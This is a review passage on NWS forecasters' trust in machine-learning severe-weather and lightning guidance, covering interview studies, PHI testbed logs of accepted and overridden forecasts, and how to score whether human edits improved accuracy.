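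Forecasters use the terms "trustworthiness", "explainability" and "interpretability" differently from the technical literature. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 NWS forecasters what the terms meant to them and reported preliminary results in a conference abstract, *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*. The forecasters focused on their own experience with a product, its user interface, and whether they could use it when talking to colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters, while the technical literature focuses on the model's performance and how it works. A developer could therefore add a chart of influential inputs and consider the model explained, even though the forecaster still had no good way to tell an emergency manager why the risk had gone up.

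Definitions of trust vary too. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) presents a definition that covers both relying on something and putting faith in it when the outcome is uncertain, which blurs Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. In the same slides, trustworthiness is a person's assessment of whether something should be trusted. By that definition, a forecaster's rating of 8 is an opinion and doesn't establish that the product deserves trust.

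*(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't completely guarantee trustworthiness or build it entirely into a system. They can improve a model's accuracy and publish its weaknesses, but whether forecasters find it trustworthy also depends on their experience and needs.

### Hopes, worries and misconceptions

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines the 16 severe-weather interviews with 13 more about coastal fog. The fog interviews ran from December 2022 to July 2023 and used a prototype neural network that forecast fog up to a day ahead. All 29 forecasters also answered general questions about machine learning, and their knowledge of it ranged from almost none to graduate research.

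Most forecasters hoped for more accurate guidance. Many thought machine learning could find patterns in more data than a person can examine. Several looked forward to models that ran faster or showed more detail. Some expected that better guidance would leave them more time to explain the forecast to the people who depend on it.

The forecasters worried mostly about situations unlike those in the training data. Several doubted that a model could predict extreme or rare events after being trained on so few of them. One forecaster with a graduate education in machine learning feared that people would come to trust a tool and then use it outside the conditions it was trained on, where it could "totally fall apart". The same forecaster would trust a physics-based model more for extremes.

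The worry about training data is well founded, and TORP's poorer results in the West are an example. The preference for physics-based models needs testing for each hazard and lead time, because StormScope and the physics-based WoFS both did poorly at predicting the most intense echoes two hours ahead.

Some forecasters also worried about models whose workings they couldn't see. One of the fog forecasters, whose interview included information on what influenced the model, said verification was useful but people also needed "a bit of a peek under the hood". This forecaster had seen colleagues grow more comfortable with a blend of conventional weather models once they could see what went into it.

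Several forecasters wrongly thought that a machine-learning model keeps learning from its mistakes. Developers usually train a model once and then run it unchanged, perhaps retraining it from time to time. A forecaster who sees a model mishandle a storm and assumes it has since learned from the error may trust it in the next similar storm, when it is likely to make the same mistake. After an upgrade, forecasters' experience with the old version may no longer apply.

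The other misconception was that machine learning is free of human bias, which is why one forecaster liked it. A model learns from data and labels that people give it. The product that some of these forecasters reviewed, for example, learned from storm types that people had assigned by hand.

Another prominent fear among the forecasters was losing their jobs or being cut out of the forecasting process. They nevertheless said they would accept any tool that helped them protect the public, and none opposed machine learning outright. Wirz and colleagues point out that opponents may have declined to take part or may not have felt comfortable telling the researchers about their opposition.

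Attitudes seemed to change during the study. Early participants tended to talk about what machine learning might do one day. Later participants could more often name particular models, and some had used them in real forecasting. Their support also came with more reservations, although the number of strong enthusiasts stayed about the same.

The severe-weather interviews all came before the fog interviews, so these changes may partly reflect different hazards and regions. The severe-weather group had seven forecasters from the Central region and none from the West or Alaska, while the fog group had none from the Central region and six from the West and Alaska. No one was interviewed twice, so the study can't show that any forecaster's views changed. The last interviews took place two years before ProbSevere version 3 entered routine use.

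### Whether forecasters hold machine learning to a different standard

If forecasters distrust machine learning itself, they should rate a product lower when they know it uses machine learning. The researchers tested this by randomly assigning 17 of the 29 forecasters to an interview that used the terms "AI" and "machine learning" throughout. The other 12 saw the same technical details but heard the product called only "new guidance" until near the end.

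In the severe-weather interviews, ten forecasters had the labeled version and six had the other. Cains and colleagues found no meaningful differences in the two groups' trust assessments. When the 12 learned what they had been looking at, none said it made them think less of the product. Some were more enthusiastic. One admitted that they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better, but doubted this was the right way to think. Another said it made knowing about the training data especially important.

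This is weak evidence that the label has no effect, because the groups were small and the unlabeled version still named the technique, which let several participants work out what it was. The label's wording may matter more than its presence. Only one of the 29 participants preferred the term "artificial intelligence" to "machine learning", and several associated "artificial intelligence" with films and news stories in which things go wrong.

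*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed participants in a 2021 testbed experiment. According to McGovern, the 133 participants included forecasters, researchers and students. They evaluated machine-learning products much as they did other guidance. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed more from one another, disagreeing about what makes a new product succeed in operations. Developers who rely on their own sense of what matters could therefore misjudge what forecasters want.

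These results make it less likely that opacity alone explains forecasters' hesitancy. Conventional weather models are also too complicated for forecasters to trace during a shift, and forecasters learned to use them by seeing how they performed. But forecasters who volunteer for a testbed are probably more open to new tools than their colleagues.

### What forecasters say and how they judge forecasts

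All of this evidence is self-reported. The interviewees never had to decide whether to act on the guidance, and they had nothing to lose if it was wrong. Cains and colleagues found no obvious inconsistencies between the forecasters' survey answers and their comments while thinking aloud, but they suggest comparing the results with what forecasters do in real training and operations.

A 2024 testbed study by Madsen and colleagues, which McGovern summarizes, compared people's opinions of forecasts with the forecasts' measured accuracy. Over five weeks, forecasters and researchers rated seven-day forecasts from three global machine-learning models and from the Global Forecast System (GFS), a conventional American model. They gave the GFS the highest average rating and chose it as the best model on 11 of 20 days. They chose GraphCast, the highest-rated machine-learning model, on four days, although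 its average rating was statistically similar to that of the GFS.

The participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored better on objective measures. The researchers think this was probably because its maps contained more realistic detail. If so, they were giving the GFS credit for detail that didn't make its forecasts more accurate.

The same tendency could affect how forecasters judge predicted radar images, although a seven-day forecast is very different from a nowcast. In that study it favored the conventional model because the machine-learning forecasts were less detailed, but StormScope's images are sharp, so it could favor machine learning instead.

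## What forecasters accept and what they override

Researchers can log forecasters' actions to see how they use guidance, rather than relying on the opinions they give in interviews and ratings. The software in the testbed for probabilistic hazard information (PHI) kept such a log. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four rounds of this testing, one each spring from 2014 to 2017.

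Each round lasted three weeks, with two or three National Weather Service forecasters at a time. On most days they worked through one replayed event and one live event. From 2015, emergency managers also took part and used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens.

| Year | Forecasters | Main automated guidance for storms |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 6 | Radar estimates of hail size |
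| 2015 | 6 | ProbSevere; radar-based tornado objects |
| 2016 | 9 | ProbSevere; tornado areas drawn by hand |
| 2017 | 9 | ProbSevere with better tracking and machine-learning predictions of how its probability would change |

Three of the 2017 forecasters had taken part before, so the table covers 27 different people. Karstens and colleagues recruited them from different regions and backgrounds but warn that the findings may not apply to all forecasters.

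ProbSevere was also much simpler then than it is now. *Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm* (Harrison, 2018) describes it as a naive Bayesian classifier. It starts with the overall probability that a storm is severe, then adjusts it according to how typical each measurement is of severe and non-severe storms, treating the measurements as if they were independent. The 2014–15 version used only five: atmospheric instability, wind shear, a radar estimate of hail size, and two satellite measures of how fast the cloud top was growing and turning to ice. Forecasters could understand this more easily than a large random forest or neural network, so the logs are weak evidence of how they treat models they can't inspect. Harrison says ProbSevere looked 120 minutes ahead, while *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015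 Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) says 60.

### Four levels of automation

In the PHI system, each threatening storm appears on the map as an object, which is an outline with a set of attributes attached. These include the storm's speed and direction, a curve showing how the probability of severe weather changes over time, and a text discussion. The software can supply a first guess for all of them. After watching forecasters in 2015, the researchers described four ways of dividing the work:

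| Level | Who controls the outline | Who controls the other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | Shared |
| 3. Automated geometry | Software | Shared |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Software |

The testbed's levels are adapted from a scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. They label who controlled what, and a higher level isn't necessarily better. Human-factors researchers still argue about such scales, and Jamieson and Skraaning wrote one of several replies to a paper on the subject.

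In an invented example using the 2017 version of the software, the software outlines a new storm at 5:00 p.m. and gives it a 12% chance of becoming severe. It attaches an advisory, which is one step below a warning and is the default for every automated storm. It then updates the outline about every two minutes. The forecaster does nothing, so the storm is at level 4.

By 5:20 the probability has reached 60%, and the radar shows a growing hail core. The forecaster opens the object and keeps the outline, but raises the probability to 75%, turns the track slightly to the right, writes two sentences about hail and upgrades the advisory to a warning. This is a partial override, at level 3. The software still moves the outline, but the forecaster must now update the probability, direction and text.

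At 5:40 the largest hail is falling just south of the outline. The forecaster redraws the outline, which moves the storm to level 2 and makes the forecaster responsible for its shape as well. Fifteen minutes later the automated outline fits again, so the forecaster returns control of the outline to the software and the storm goes back to level 3. At 6:20 the storm is weakening, and the forecaster gives the software full control.

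Karstens and colleagues list six such transfers of control. A forecaster can take over:

- the whole object;
- the outline, leaving at least one other attribute automated;
- at least one other attribute, leaving the outline automated.

The forecaster can also release:

- other attributes, while keeping the outline;
- the outline, while keeping at least one other attribute;
- the whole object.

Releasing control was harder in earlier years. According to James and colleagues, a forecaster who took over an attribute in 2016 could not return it to the software and had to maintain it until the object ended. Karstens and colleagues describe a checkbox that year for switching control of the outline back and forth, but they agree that the tools for moving between levels were inadequate. As a result, forecasters hesitated to take over objects. Some probably left a slightly wrong outline alone to avoid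 having to maintain it, and the log would have recorded this as acceptance.

### How acceptance changed from year to year

In 2015, forecasters produced about 60% of their forecasts manually (level 1) and split the rest between levels 2 and 3. In 2016, they produced over 80% at level 3 and split the rest between levels 1 and 2. In 2017 the split was slightly more even, but forecasters still used level 3 most. These shares exclude storms that forecasters left entirely to the software.

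ProbSevere changed little between 2015 and 2016. Karstens and colleagues attribute the differences between years mainly to the tools forecasters had for working with it, so the jump from 2015 to 2016 may not reflect a rapid growth in trust.

In 2015, the tornado guidance created an object wherever radar showed a sharp enough change in wind across a short distance. It produced far too many, so forecasters deleted them and started over, and they recommended drawing tornado areas by hand. This was realistic because an office seldom has many tornado warnings in effect at once. An analysis that Karstens and colleagues cite found that an office's peak number of simultaneous tornado warnings was five or fewer about 97% of the time. Forecasters in 2016 told James and colleagues that they could comfortably manage four or five objects.

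The researchers followed this advice, so forecasters made all tornado forecasts manually in 2016 and 2017. The yearly shares cover only forecasts that the software could have helped with, so they presumably include tornadoes in 2015 but not afterwards. If so, the manual share fell partly because it no longer included the hazard for which forecasters had most often rejected the guidance.

### When the software lost track of a storm

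Forecasters also took control when the tracking broke. ProbSevere numbered each storm it outlined and followed the storm's center from one update to the next. When two storms merged, the center could jump several miles, and the software might treat the result as a new storm with a new number. The forecaster's warning and text were attached to the old number, so they could disappear from the emergency managers' screens.

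Harrison calls a break "justified" if the storm actually merged, split or changed shape, and "unjustified" if the number changed for no visible meteorological reason. Forecasters had to deal with both kinds, and in 2015 they often did so by taking over the object, which stopped the error but gave them more to maintain. Harrison reports that forecasters often cited unreliable tracking as a reason not to use the automated guidance.

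When ProbSevere's tracking failed, a forecaster who switched to a fully manual object to keep a warning on the screen also gave up the automated probability, which may still have been right. A count of manual forecasts therefore can't distinguish forecasters who rejected the probability from those who were only working around a tracking failure.

During the 2016 round, the developers changed the software to keep the forecaster's old object on the screen when its track broke, and to hide any new object that overlapped it. The forecaster could then end the old object or transfer its history to the new one. James and colleagues describe a blue outline, added in the second week, that showed a proposed merger or split for the forecaster to accept or block. These tools worked well when breaks were rare, but they added to the forecaster's work when neighboring storms merged and separated several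 times.

For 2017, Harrison and colleagues added an algorithm that projected each storm's recent path forward to the time of the latest radar data. If the center of an apparently new storm was within 10 km of the projected position, the algorithm could give it the old number. It also had rules for mergers and splits. In tests on data from April to June 2015, the algorithm reduced the number of separately tracked objects by about 20%. Karstens and colleagues also noticed far fewer unjustified breaks in the 2017 testbed, although they call this evidence anecdotal.

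### Edits that the software did not save

The 2016 figure of over 80% probably overstates how satisfied forecasters were with the automated outlines. In 2015, the software was set to switch between levels 2 and 3 based on whether the forecaster adjusted the outline on the map. Forecasters found this confusing, so the developers added the checkbox. But the tools for reshaping an outline still appeared when the checkbox gave control to the software, and forecasters sometimes used them, issued the forecast and lost their changes.

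Those forecasts counted as level 3, even though the forecaster had tried to change the outline. Karstens and colleagues think this helps explain why there were so few level 2 forecasts that year. Training partly solved the problem in 2016, and in 2017 the developers removed the reshaping tools from level 3.

Some of the change between years could also come from differences in the forecasters, most of whom were new each year, and in the storms they worked on. Karstens and colleagues found that the yearly groups differed more from each other than individuals within a group did. This fits their explanation that the software mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, because they altered several features at once.

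### Which parts of the first guess forecasters changed

For forecasts at levels 2 and 3, the logs also show which attributes forecasters replaced:

| Part of the ProbSevere first guess | Share overridden, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|
| Discussion text | Over 80% |
| Probability trend | Over 80% |
| Speed | 40–50% |
| Direction | 40–50% |
| Outline | About 10% in 2016, 20% in 2017 |

These percentages exclude objects at levels 1 and 4. Suppose forecasters leave 50 of 100 storms to the software, draw 10 by hand and share control of the other 40. If they change the probability trend for 34 of those 40, the override rate is 85%. But forecasters set the trend for only 44 of the 100 storms, including the 10 drawn by hand.

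Forecasters often overrode the automated discussion text because they were writing for people who needed an explanation. In 2017, six emergency managers rated how important each part of the forecast was to their decisions, and all six gave the discussion 10 out of 10. Forecasters used it to explain what a storm was doing and how confident they were. They also reread their own notes when they returned to a storm after working on others. They could replace the automated text for these reasons and still trust the automated probability.

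Overrides of the probability trend are harder to interpret. In 2015 and 2016, ProbSevere supplied only a current probability, and the software drew a straight line from it down to zero at the end of the forecast. For a 40-minute forecast starting at 60%, the line would show 45% after 10 minutes and 30% after 20, even if the storm was intensifying. Forecasters therefore had good reason to replace the line even if they agreed with the initial probability. In one 2016 case with large, well-developed storms, James and colleagues found that forecasters were comfortable raising the initial probability and often replaced the line with a bell-shaped curve.

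In 2017 the developers replaced the line with predictions from several machine-learning models trained to estimate how ProbSevere's probability would change as the storm evolved. Forecasters' use of the first-guess probability rose from about 5% of forecasts in 2016 to about 30% in 2017, and Karstens and colleagues think the new predictions were the likely cause. Harrison takes using the first-guess probability to mean that forecasters kept ProbSevere's current value as the starting point of their own trend.

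This is plausible, because forecasters have less reason to replace a whole curve if its shape makes sense. But the developers also changed what the number meant. In 2016, forecasters had to give a probability and a separate confidence rating, and emergency managers were confused when the two seemed to conflict. The 2017 software combined them under the label "forecast confidence". No group used the new label with the old straight line, so the effect of the predictions remains uncertain.

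### Frequent edits and small edits

Harrison concludes from the testbed results that forecasters had a "general distrust" of the automated guidance, which led them to adjust it often. But in his own 2017 measurements of replayed cases, forecasters' probabilities differed from the new first guess by a median of only about 3 percentage points, and most of the changes were increases.

An override rate counts every change equally, so raising a probability from 92% to 95% counts the same as raising it from 20% to 95%. A forecaster who makes many small changes may agree with the guidance and be adjusting it to match their own wording or experience.

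The median change of 3 points doesn't prove that forecasters closely agreed with the first guess. The 2017 replays featured unusually severe weather, and nearly all the storms for which forecasters issued warnings had a current ProbSevere probability above 90%, which left little room to raise it. Some changes were also much larger than the median. Twenty minutes into the forecast, the median probability was 88% for forecasters and 77% for the first guess. Beyond 45 minutes, forecasters' probabilities fell sharply while the automated ones stayed high, although only 47 warnings lasted that long.

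Harrison suggests that the models' and forecasters' numbers meant somewhat different things. The models were predicting ProbSevere's future output, whereas the forecasters were also expressing their own confidence, which fell as they looked further ahead. The two numbers for a storm at 50 minutes might therefore differ partly because of this difference in meaning. This doesn't establish whether the forecasters' edits made the forecasts more accurate.

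In the 2017 replays, forecasters also issued shorter warnings than the software recommended. Most lasted 45 minutes or less, and none lasted more than an hour. Official policy in 2014 recommended a maximum of 45 minutes for tornado warnings and 60 for severe thunderstorm warnings. Forecasters may have doubted the longer predictions, but they may also have kept to the limits they used at work.

### Why forecasters left weak storms to the software

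Forecasters divided their attention mainly by storm severity. They tended to leave weak storms at level 4 and wanted complete control of the most dangerous ones. They took over more of an object as its storm strengthened and released it as the storm weakened. Harrison reports that forecasters in 2015 and 2016 generally didn't work directly with objects whose probability was 15% or lower.

Most of the objects that ProbSevere creates have low probabilities. In one month of data from 2015, over 90% had a maximum probability below 10%. A forecaster who can manage four or five objects can't examine them all. If the software draws a storm's outline a little too far north, the mistake will rarely matter when the storm is weak, but when the storm has large hail, it could leave part of a town outside the warning.

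Forecasters can also contribute more when a storm is dangerous. They can examine its structure on radar, use spotter reports that ProbSevere doesn't receive and explain the threat to emergency managers. In interviews and surveys from 2016, Ling, James and colleagues found that busy forecasters adjusted the information for the most severe threats and left the lesser ones to the software.

The system encouraged this division of work. Every automated object started as an advisory, and only a forecaster could upgrade it to a warning. The designers wanted to preserve expert judgment for warnings, so a serious storm needed a forecaster even if its automated forecast was excellent. About two-thirds of the products forecasters issued in 2016 and 2017 were warnings, though the share for individual forecasters ranged from 50% to 95%.

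When forecasters left the forecast for a weak storm unchanged, they may have examined the storm and judged the forecast good enough, or they may never have looked at it. The log doesn't show which, and this matters most if the software gives a low probability to a storm that is about to become dangerous.

### What an override rate can show

It is difficult even to count how often forecasters rejected automation completely. James and colleagues report that forecasters created fully manual objects only 5% of the time in 2016. In Karstens and colleagues' figures for the same year, manual forecasts and those with a forecaster's outline together make up less than 20%. Harrison reports that forecasters drew more than one-third of new hazard areas by hand.

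These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. James and colleagues exclude tornadoes. Karstens and colleagues count forecasts that the software could have helped with, including updates. Harrison's figure covers all new areas and probably includes tornadoes. A reader who saw only his figure would get a much less favorable impression of how forecasters viewed the automation.

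The reasons for an override are harder to determine. Suppose the log shows that a forecaster raised a storm's probability from 60% to 75%. The forecaster may have thought ProbSevere was wrong, received a hail report that it didn't use, wanted the number to match their written discussion, or needed to replace a straight-line trend that made no sense for a growing storm. All four reasons produce the same log entry, but only the first is clearly distrust of the model.

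The interviews provide some evidence of distrust. Ling and colleagues report that forecasters were neutral to somewhat confident in the automated guidance. They used it to confirm their own analysis when the two agreed, and trusted their own analysis more when they disagreed. Forecasters also complained of a "lack of control" when objects merged or split unexpectedly. Better tracking would address that complaint, but it might not make them more willing to accept a probability that contradicted their reading of the radar.

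Forecasters relied more often on the automated probabilities for lightning, mainly because they had little training or experience in forecasting it. They don't normally issue lightning warnings, so they had few past cases to check the guidance against. A low override rate for lightning may therefore mean only that forecasters had no firm view of their own. Some worried that less experienced colleagues might accept guidance for other hazards in the same way, without examining the storm closely enough.

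The PHI logs also lack the unaided first decision that Schemmer and colleagues' method requires, because the automated object was usually on the screen before the forecaster decided. A future test could collect one for a sample of storms by asking the forecaster for a quick probability before showing the object. It could also record the size of each edit and ask for a one-word reason, such as "radar", "report", "wording" or "software". These questions would take time during a busy event, so researchers might have to ask some afterward, using a recording of the forecaster's screen.

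## Whether forecasters' overrides improve the forecast

To find out whether an edit helped, researchers need the automated forecast, the forecaster's version, and a record of what the storm did. The PHI software logged the first two, so researchers could attempt the comparison in a few small studies, all of which used guidance from 2014 to 2017.

### How to score an edit

The Brier score is one of the most common measures for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, according to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023). For each storm, the error is the difference between the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better.

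In this invented example, a forecaster edits the automated probability of severe weather for five storms:

| Storm | Automated | Edited | Severe? | Automated score | Edited score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| D | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| E | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.158 | 0.074 |

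Four of the five edits made the forecast worse, but the correction to storm A was so large that the average score still improved, falling by more than half. Someone who counted only how many edits helped would wrongly advise this forecaster to stop editing. Without storm A, however, the edits would have worsened the average score, more than doubling it from 0.038 to 0.083.

If the forecaster warns whenever the probability is above 25%, warnings based on the automated forecasts cover two of the three severe storms and include one false alarm. Warnings based on the edited forecasts cover all three storms, with the same false alarm. Only the edit to storm A changed a warning decision, so the four harmful edits did not affect the warnings.

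Checking reliability, or calibration, takes many more cases, grouped by forecast probability. The forecasts in a group can be so far off that the forecaster would have done better to give the overall frequency every time. For example, if 10% of all storms produce hail, a 50% forecast gets a better Brier score than a constant 10% only when more than 30% of the storms given that forecast produce hail, because the score is better for whichever probability is closer to the observed frequency.

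### Human and automated forecasts in 2014

*Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled test. Six forecasters worked through replays of two hail events, one in the Dallas–Fort Worth area and the other around Springfield, Missouri. They used the existing warning software for the control case and the PHI tool for the test case.

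*Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015) reported that forecasters' probabilities were more skillful than conventional warnings. This comparison doesn't show whether overrides help, because people produced both the probabilities and the warnings.

Karstens and colleagues later wrote that, in the same experiment, automated guidance could give more reliable probabilities than forecasters and less false alarm area (the part of a warned area where nothing happens). But the automated forecasts did worse on the traditional verification measures. In the 2015 paper, raising the probability needed to count an area as warned also reduced false alarm area and worsened the traditional scores. The paper attributes the worse scores partly to applying a method designed for yes-or-no warnings to probabilities.

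Harrison reports that the forecasters were fairly reliable at low probabilities, but their middle and high probabilities were much too high. On average, hail followed their forecasts about as often as it occurred overall, whatever probability they had given. The high probabilities from an early model similar to ProbSevere were also too high, but by much less, and most of the model's forecasts were better than using hail's overall frequency as the forecast.

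This is the strongest evidence that forecasters' probabilities can be worse than the automated ones, but the scoring favored the automation. The researchers counted hail as occurring wherever the radar-based estimate of hail size reached 1 inch. The automated guidance used the same kind of estimate, so the same error could affect both the guidance and the outcome used to score it. A forecaster who correctly doubted a radar estimate would have lost points for doing so. The forecasters were also new to the task and had about a week to learn how to attach probabilities to individual storms.

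### Where edits helped and hurt in 2017

*Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance*, a conference abstract by Harrison, Karstens and McGovern (2017), reports that forecasters had difficulty understanding the basis for the automated guidance, and that this often led to "frequent, and sometimes detrimental, adjustments". The evidence was a preliminary analysis of the 2014 to 2016 experiments, and the abstract doesn't identify the harmful adjustments or quantify the harm.

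Harrison's results from the 2017 testbed give a partial answer. Nine forecasters worked on three replayed cases of intense storms in the central and southern Plains, each about two hours long. The PHI software turned each storm's outline into a plume, the area the outline would sweep across during the forecast. The forecasters issued 2,428 plumes for 186 automated storm objects.

Harrison made three versions of every plume. The first was what the forecaster issued. For the second, he removed any extra margin the forecaster had added around the outline. For the third, he removed all the forecaster's changes except the duration. He then checked how often each version contained the location of a storm report.

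| Result | Forecaster's version compared with automation |
|---|---|
| Plumes that contained a report when it occurred | 75% against 70% |
| Plumes issued 20–30 minutes before a report | Fewer hits |
| Plumes issued more than 35 minutes before | Generally more hits |
| Reports detected when they occurred | About 60% for both |
| Reports detected 20–35 minutes ahead | Slightly fewer |
| Reports detected more than 40 minutes ahead | Slightly more |

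The edits did some harm at lead times of about 20 to 35 minutes, though Harrison describes the difference in detection as slight. They helped a little at longer lead times, where the automation had to project the storm's path further. He concludes that forecasters added value, particularly at longer lead times.

The 5-point gain in the first row seems to have come from making the warned areas larger. In the second version of the plumes, which leaves out the extra margins, 69% of the forecasters' plumes contained a report, about the same as for the automation. A larger area will usually contain more reports even if the forecaster has no better idea where the hail will fall. The wider margins may still have been worthwhile, but Harrison did not measure false alarm area, so we can't tell from this test.

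The test also does not cover two of the forecasters' most important decisions. One was how long each warning should last. Harrison kept the forecasters' durations in all three versions so that he could compare the versions. In *Quasi-Operational Testing of Real-Time Storm-Longevity Prediction via Machine Learning*, McGovern, Karstens and colleagues (2019) call predicting in real time how long a storm will last a critical challenge for forecasters.

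Forecasters also decided which storms deserved a warning at all. Harrison's data from April to June 2015 suggest that this choice matters a lot. He assumed that someone had already picked out the storms that would produce a report, but fewer than 1% of the automated objects belonged to such storms. Under that assumption, automated plumes would have covered 80% of storm reports at the time they occurred, compared with 78% for the National Weather Service's warnings. The plumes also covered more ground, with a median of 48 square kilometers per minute of duration against 31 for the real warnings. In 2017, the "automation only" version still used the forecasters' choice of storms, so it doesn't show how the software would have done without them.

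### Whether changing the probability helped

Harrison also scored the forecasters' changes to the first-guess probabilities, which were typically about 3 percentage points. He compared the first-guess and changed probabilities with the probability that ProbSevere later gave the storm.

By this measure, the forecasters' probabilities were slightly too high early in the forecast and too low later, with a median error close to zero. The first guess was slightly too low throughout. Harrison calls the edits a net improvement, although the differences were small compared with the variation between forecasts.

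The first guess was more reliable than the forecasters' probabilities. When forecasters gave a low probability, ProbSevere's later value tended to be much higher, while the first guess was close to the right level. A median error near zero can hide this problem, because early forecasts that are too high offset later ones that are too low. However, very few forecasts were below 30%, so the result for low probabilities is based on little data.

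The larger problem is that Harrison's measure scores both the forecasters and the first guess against ProbSevere's later value, which is not an observation of severe weather. A forecaster might expect a storm to weaken and lower its probability for 40 minutes ahead to 30%. If the storm does weaken and produces no hail, but ProbSevere still gives it 90%, the forecaster's correct edit counts as a large error. The comparison is useful for testing the trend model, but it can't establish whether the edits made the forecast of severe weather more accurate.

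Forecasters probably had plenty of error to correct. In a test on storms from June 2015, the trend models together missed ProbSevere's later value by an average of 20 percentage points (11 points for the first ten minutes and 23 points after that). A typical 3-point edit could remove only a small part of such an error, so any large benefit must have come from the few storms where forecasters changed the probability much more. Harrison reports medians, from which we can learn little about those storms.

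### Nine forecasters editing lightning forecasts

The record of lightning is better, because a national network of antennas locates flashes without anyone having to report them. In *Do Forecasters Add Value to Machine Learning Algorithms of Cloud-to-Ground Lightning?*, Gregg, Calhoun and Meyer used that record to score nine forecasters in the 2017 testbed. The paper came out of a summer research program for undergraduates.

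The guidance was a random forest of 300 trees that estimated the probability of cloud-to-ground lightning and drew an object around each threatening storm. Its most important inputs were recent lightning data. All nine forecasters worked on the same two hours in east-central Florida on 1 September 2016, as Hurricane Hermine approached the state's Gulf coast. When a forecaster edited an object, the researchers replaced the automated version with the edited one, so each forecaster's score covered both human and automated work.

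The researchers calculated detection as the share of flashes that struck inside any object, and false alarms as objects without a flash. All nine forecasters detected a larger share of flashes than the automation did alone, and all nine had fewer false alarms. Most also had a lower false alarm ratio. These results make a stronger case for human edits than Harrison's, since every forecaster improved on the automation's detection and the lightning network provided a mostly separate check. (It wasn't fully separate, because recent flashes from the same network were among the algorithm's inputs.)

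But the extra detection may again have come from covering a larger area. All nine forecasters caught more flashes than the automation, but only two had more objects containing lightning. Fewer but larger objects would produce this pattern. Gregg and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for the area covered, and suggest that adding a margin to the automated objects would also raise detection. Some broadcasters who saw the forecasts in the testbed found them cluttered with large objects that didn't identify the greatest threat.

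The main comparison also counted every object as a "yes", whatever its probability, so it didn't measure the effect of changing the probabilities, which was mixed. Forecasters were more reliable than the automation at around 50% and 70%, but many were less reliable at low probabilities, where lightning occurred more often than they predicted. Harrison found a similar weakness at low probabilities in his comparison with ProbSevere. Two studies with such different hazards and methods don't establish a general rule, but low probabilities would be a sensible place to look for harmful edits.

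More editing didn't clearly lead to better forecasts. One forecaster made 343 changes and another made 12. The first had slightly better detection and a better success ratio, which Gregg and colleagues take as a sign that the changes helped. But a comparison of two people is weak evidence, and a third forecaster had the best overall balance of detection and false alarms. Halfway through, that forecaster felt overwhelmed by the number of objects and left the southern half of the area to the software. Forecasters may do better when they concentrate on fewer storms, or the storms in the northern half may have been easier to predict.

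The time frame is another limitation. Gregg and colleagues say they counted flashes from an object's start until one minute later. If they scored every object this way, they measured how well the objects matched lightning already occurring, not how well they predicted lightning over the next hour. The forecasters also found the editing tedious and doubted they could do it alongside their regular work during severe weather. An edit that improves a lightning forecast may still not be worthwhile if it takes several minutes away from checking a possible tornado.

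### Comparisons on a slower task

Evidence from day-ahead forecasting is less favorable to people. McCloskey summarizes research by Loken and colleagues, who found that, over many cases, a random forest's probabilities of severe hail were at least as good as the Storm Prediction Center's human forecasts. Those forecasters have far longer to decide than a warning forecaster does, so lack of time can't fully explain why they did no better. But the research compared separate human and machine forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a person could have improved the machine's forecast by editing it. McCloskey also notes that machine-learning methods sometimes perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data, and a forecaster's correction could be especially valuable then.

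The results for older guidance may not hold for ProbSevere version 3 or StormScope. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, so a forecaster who makes the same number of edits is more likely to change something that was already right. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize. But if they occur mainly in unusual storms, routine edits could become less valuable and occasional large edits more valuable.

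### Why a fair comparison is difficult

The dangerous and complicated storms that forecasters edit most are also harder to predict. Suppose the automated forecasts for 80 easy storms have an average Brier score of 0.05, and the forecaster leaves them alone. On another 20 storms, the automation would average 0.25, and the forecaster improves this to 0.20. The edits improve the average for all 100 storms from 0.09 to 0.08, but comparing the edited storms (0.20) with the untouched ones (0.05) would make editing look harmful. Researchers can avoid this mistake by saving the automated forecast for every edited storm, as Harrison did.

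Missing storm reports create another bias. If hail falls on empty ranchland and nobody reports it, the forecast will appear worse if the forecaster raised the storm's probability and better if they lowered it. Radar estimates of hail fill these gaps but can favor automation that relies on the same estimates, as in 2014.

Warnings can also affect which storms people report. After a warning, spotters and residents are more likely to watch for hail, and the forecast office has a reason to call and ask about it. In daily operations, an edit that leads to a warning could therefore help produce the report that makes the edit look correct. Participants in a replay of a past storm can't influence the reports, but the original warnings may have, which could favor edits that resemble the original forecasters' decisions.

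The samples are also much smaller than they look. Forecasters updated their plumes repeatedly, so Harrison's 2,428 plumes average 13 per storm object. Each forecaster encountered only 41 storm reports. A detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points even if those reports were independent, and reports from the same storm are not. Comparing two versions of the same plume reduces the uncertainty somewhat. In the lightning study, nine forecasters worked on the same two hours of unusual tropical weather, so the results show much more about differences between forecasters than between storms.

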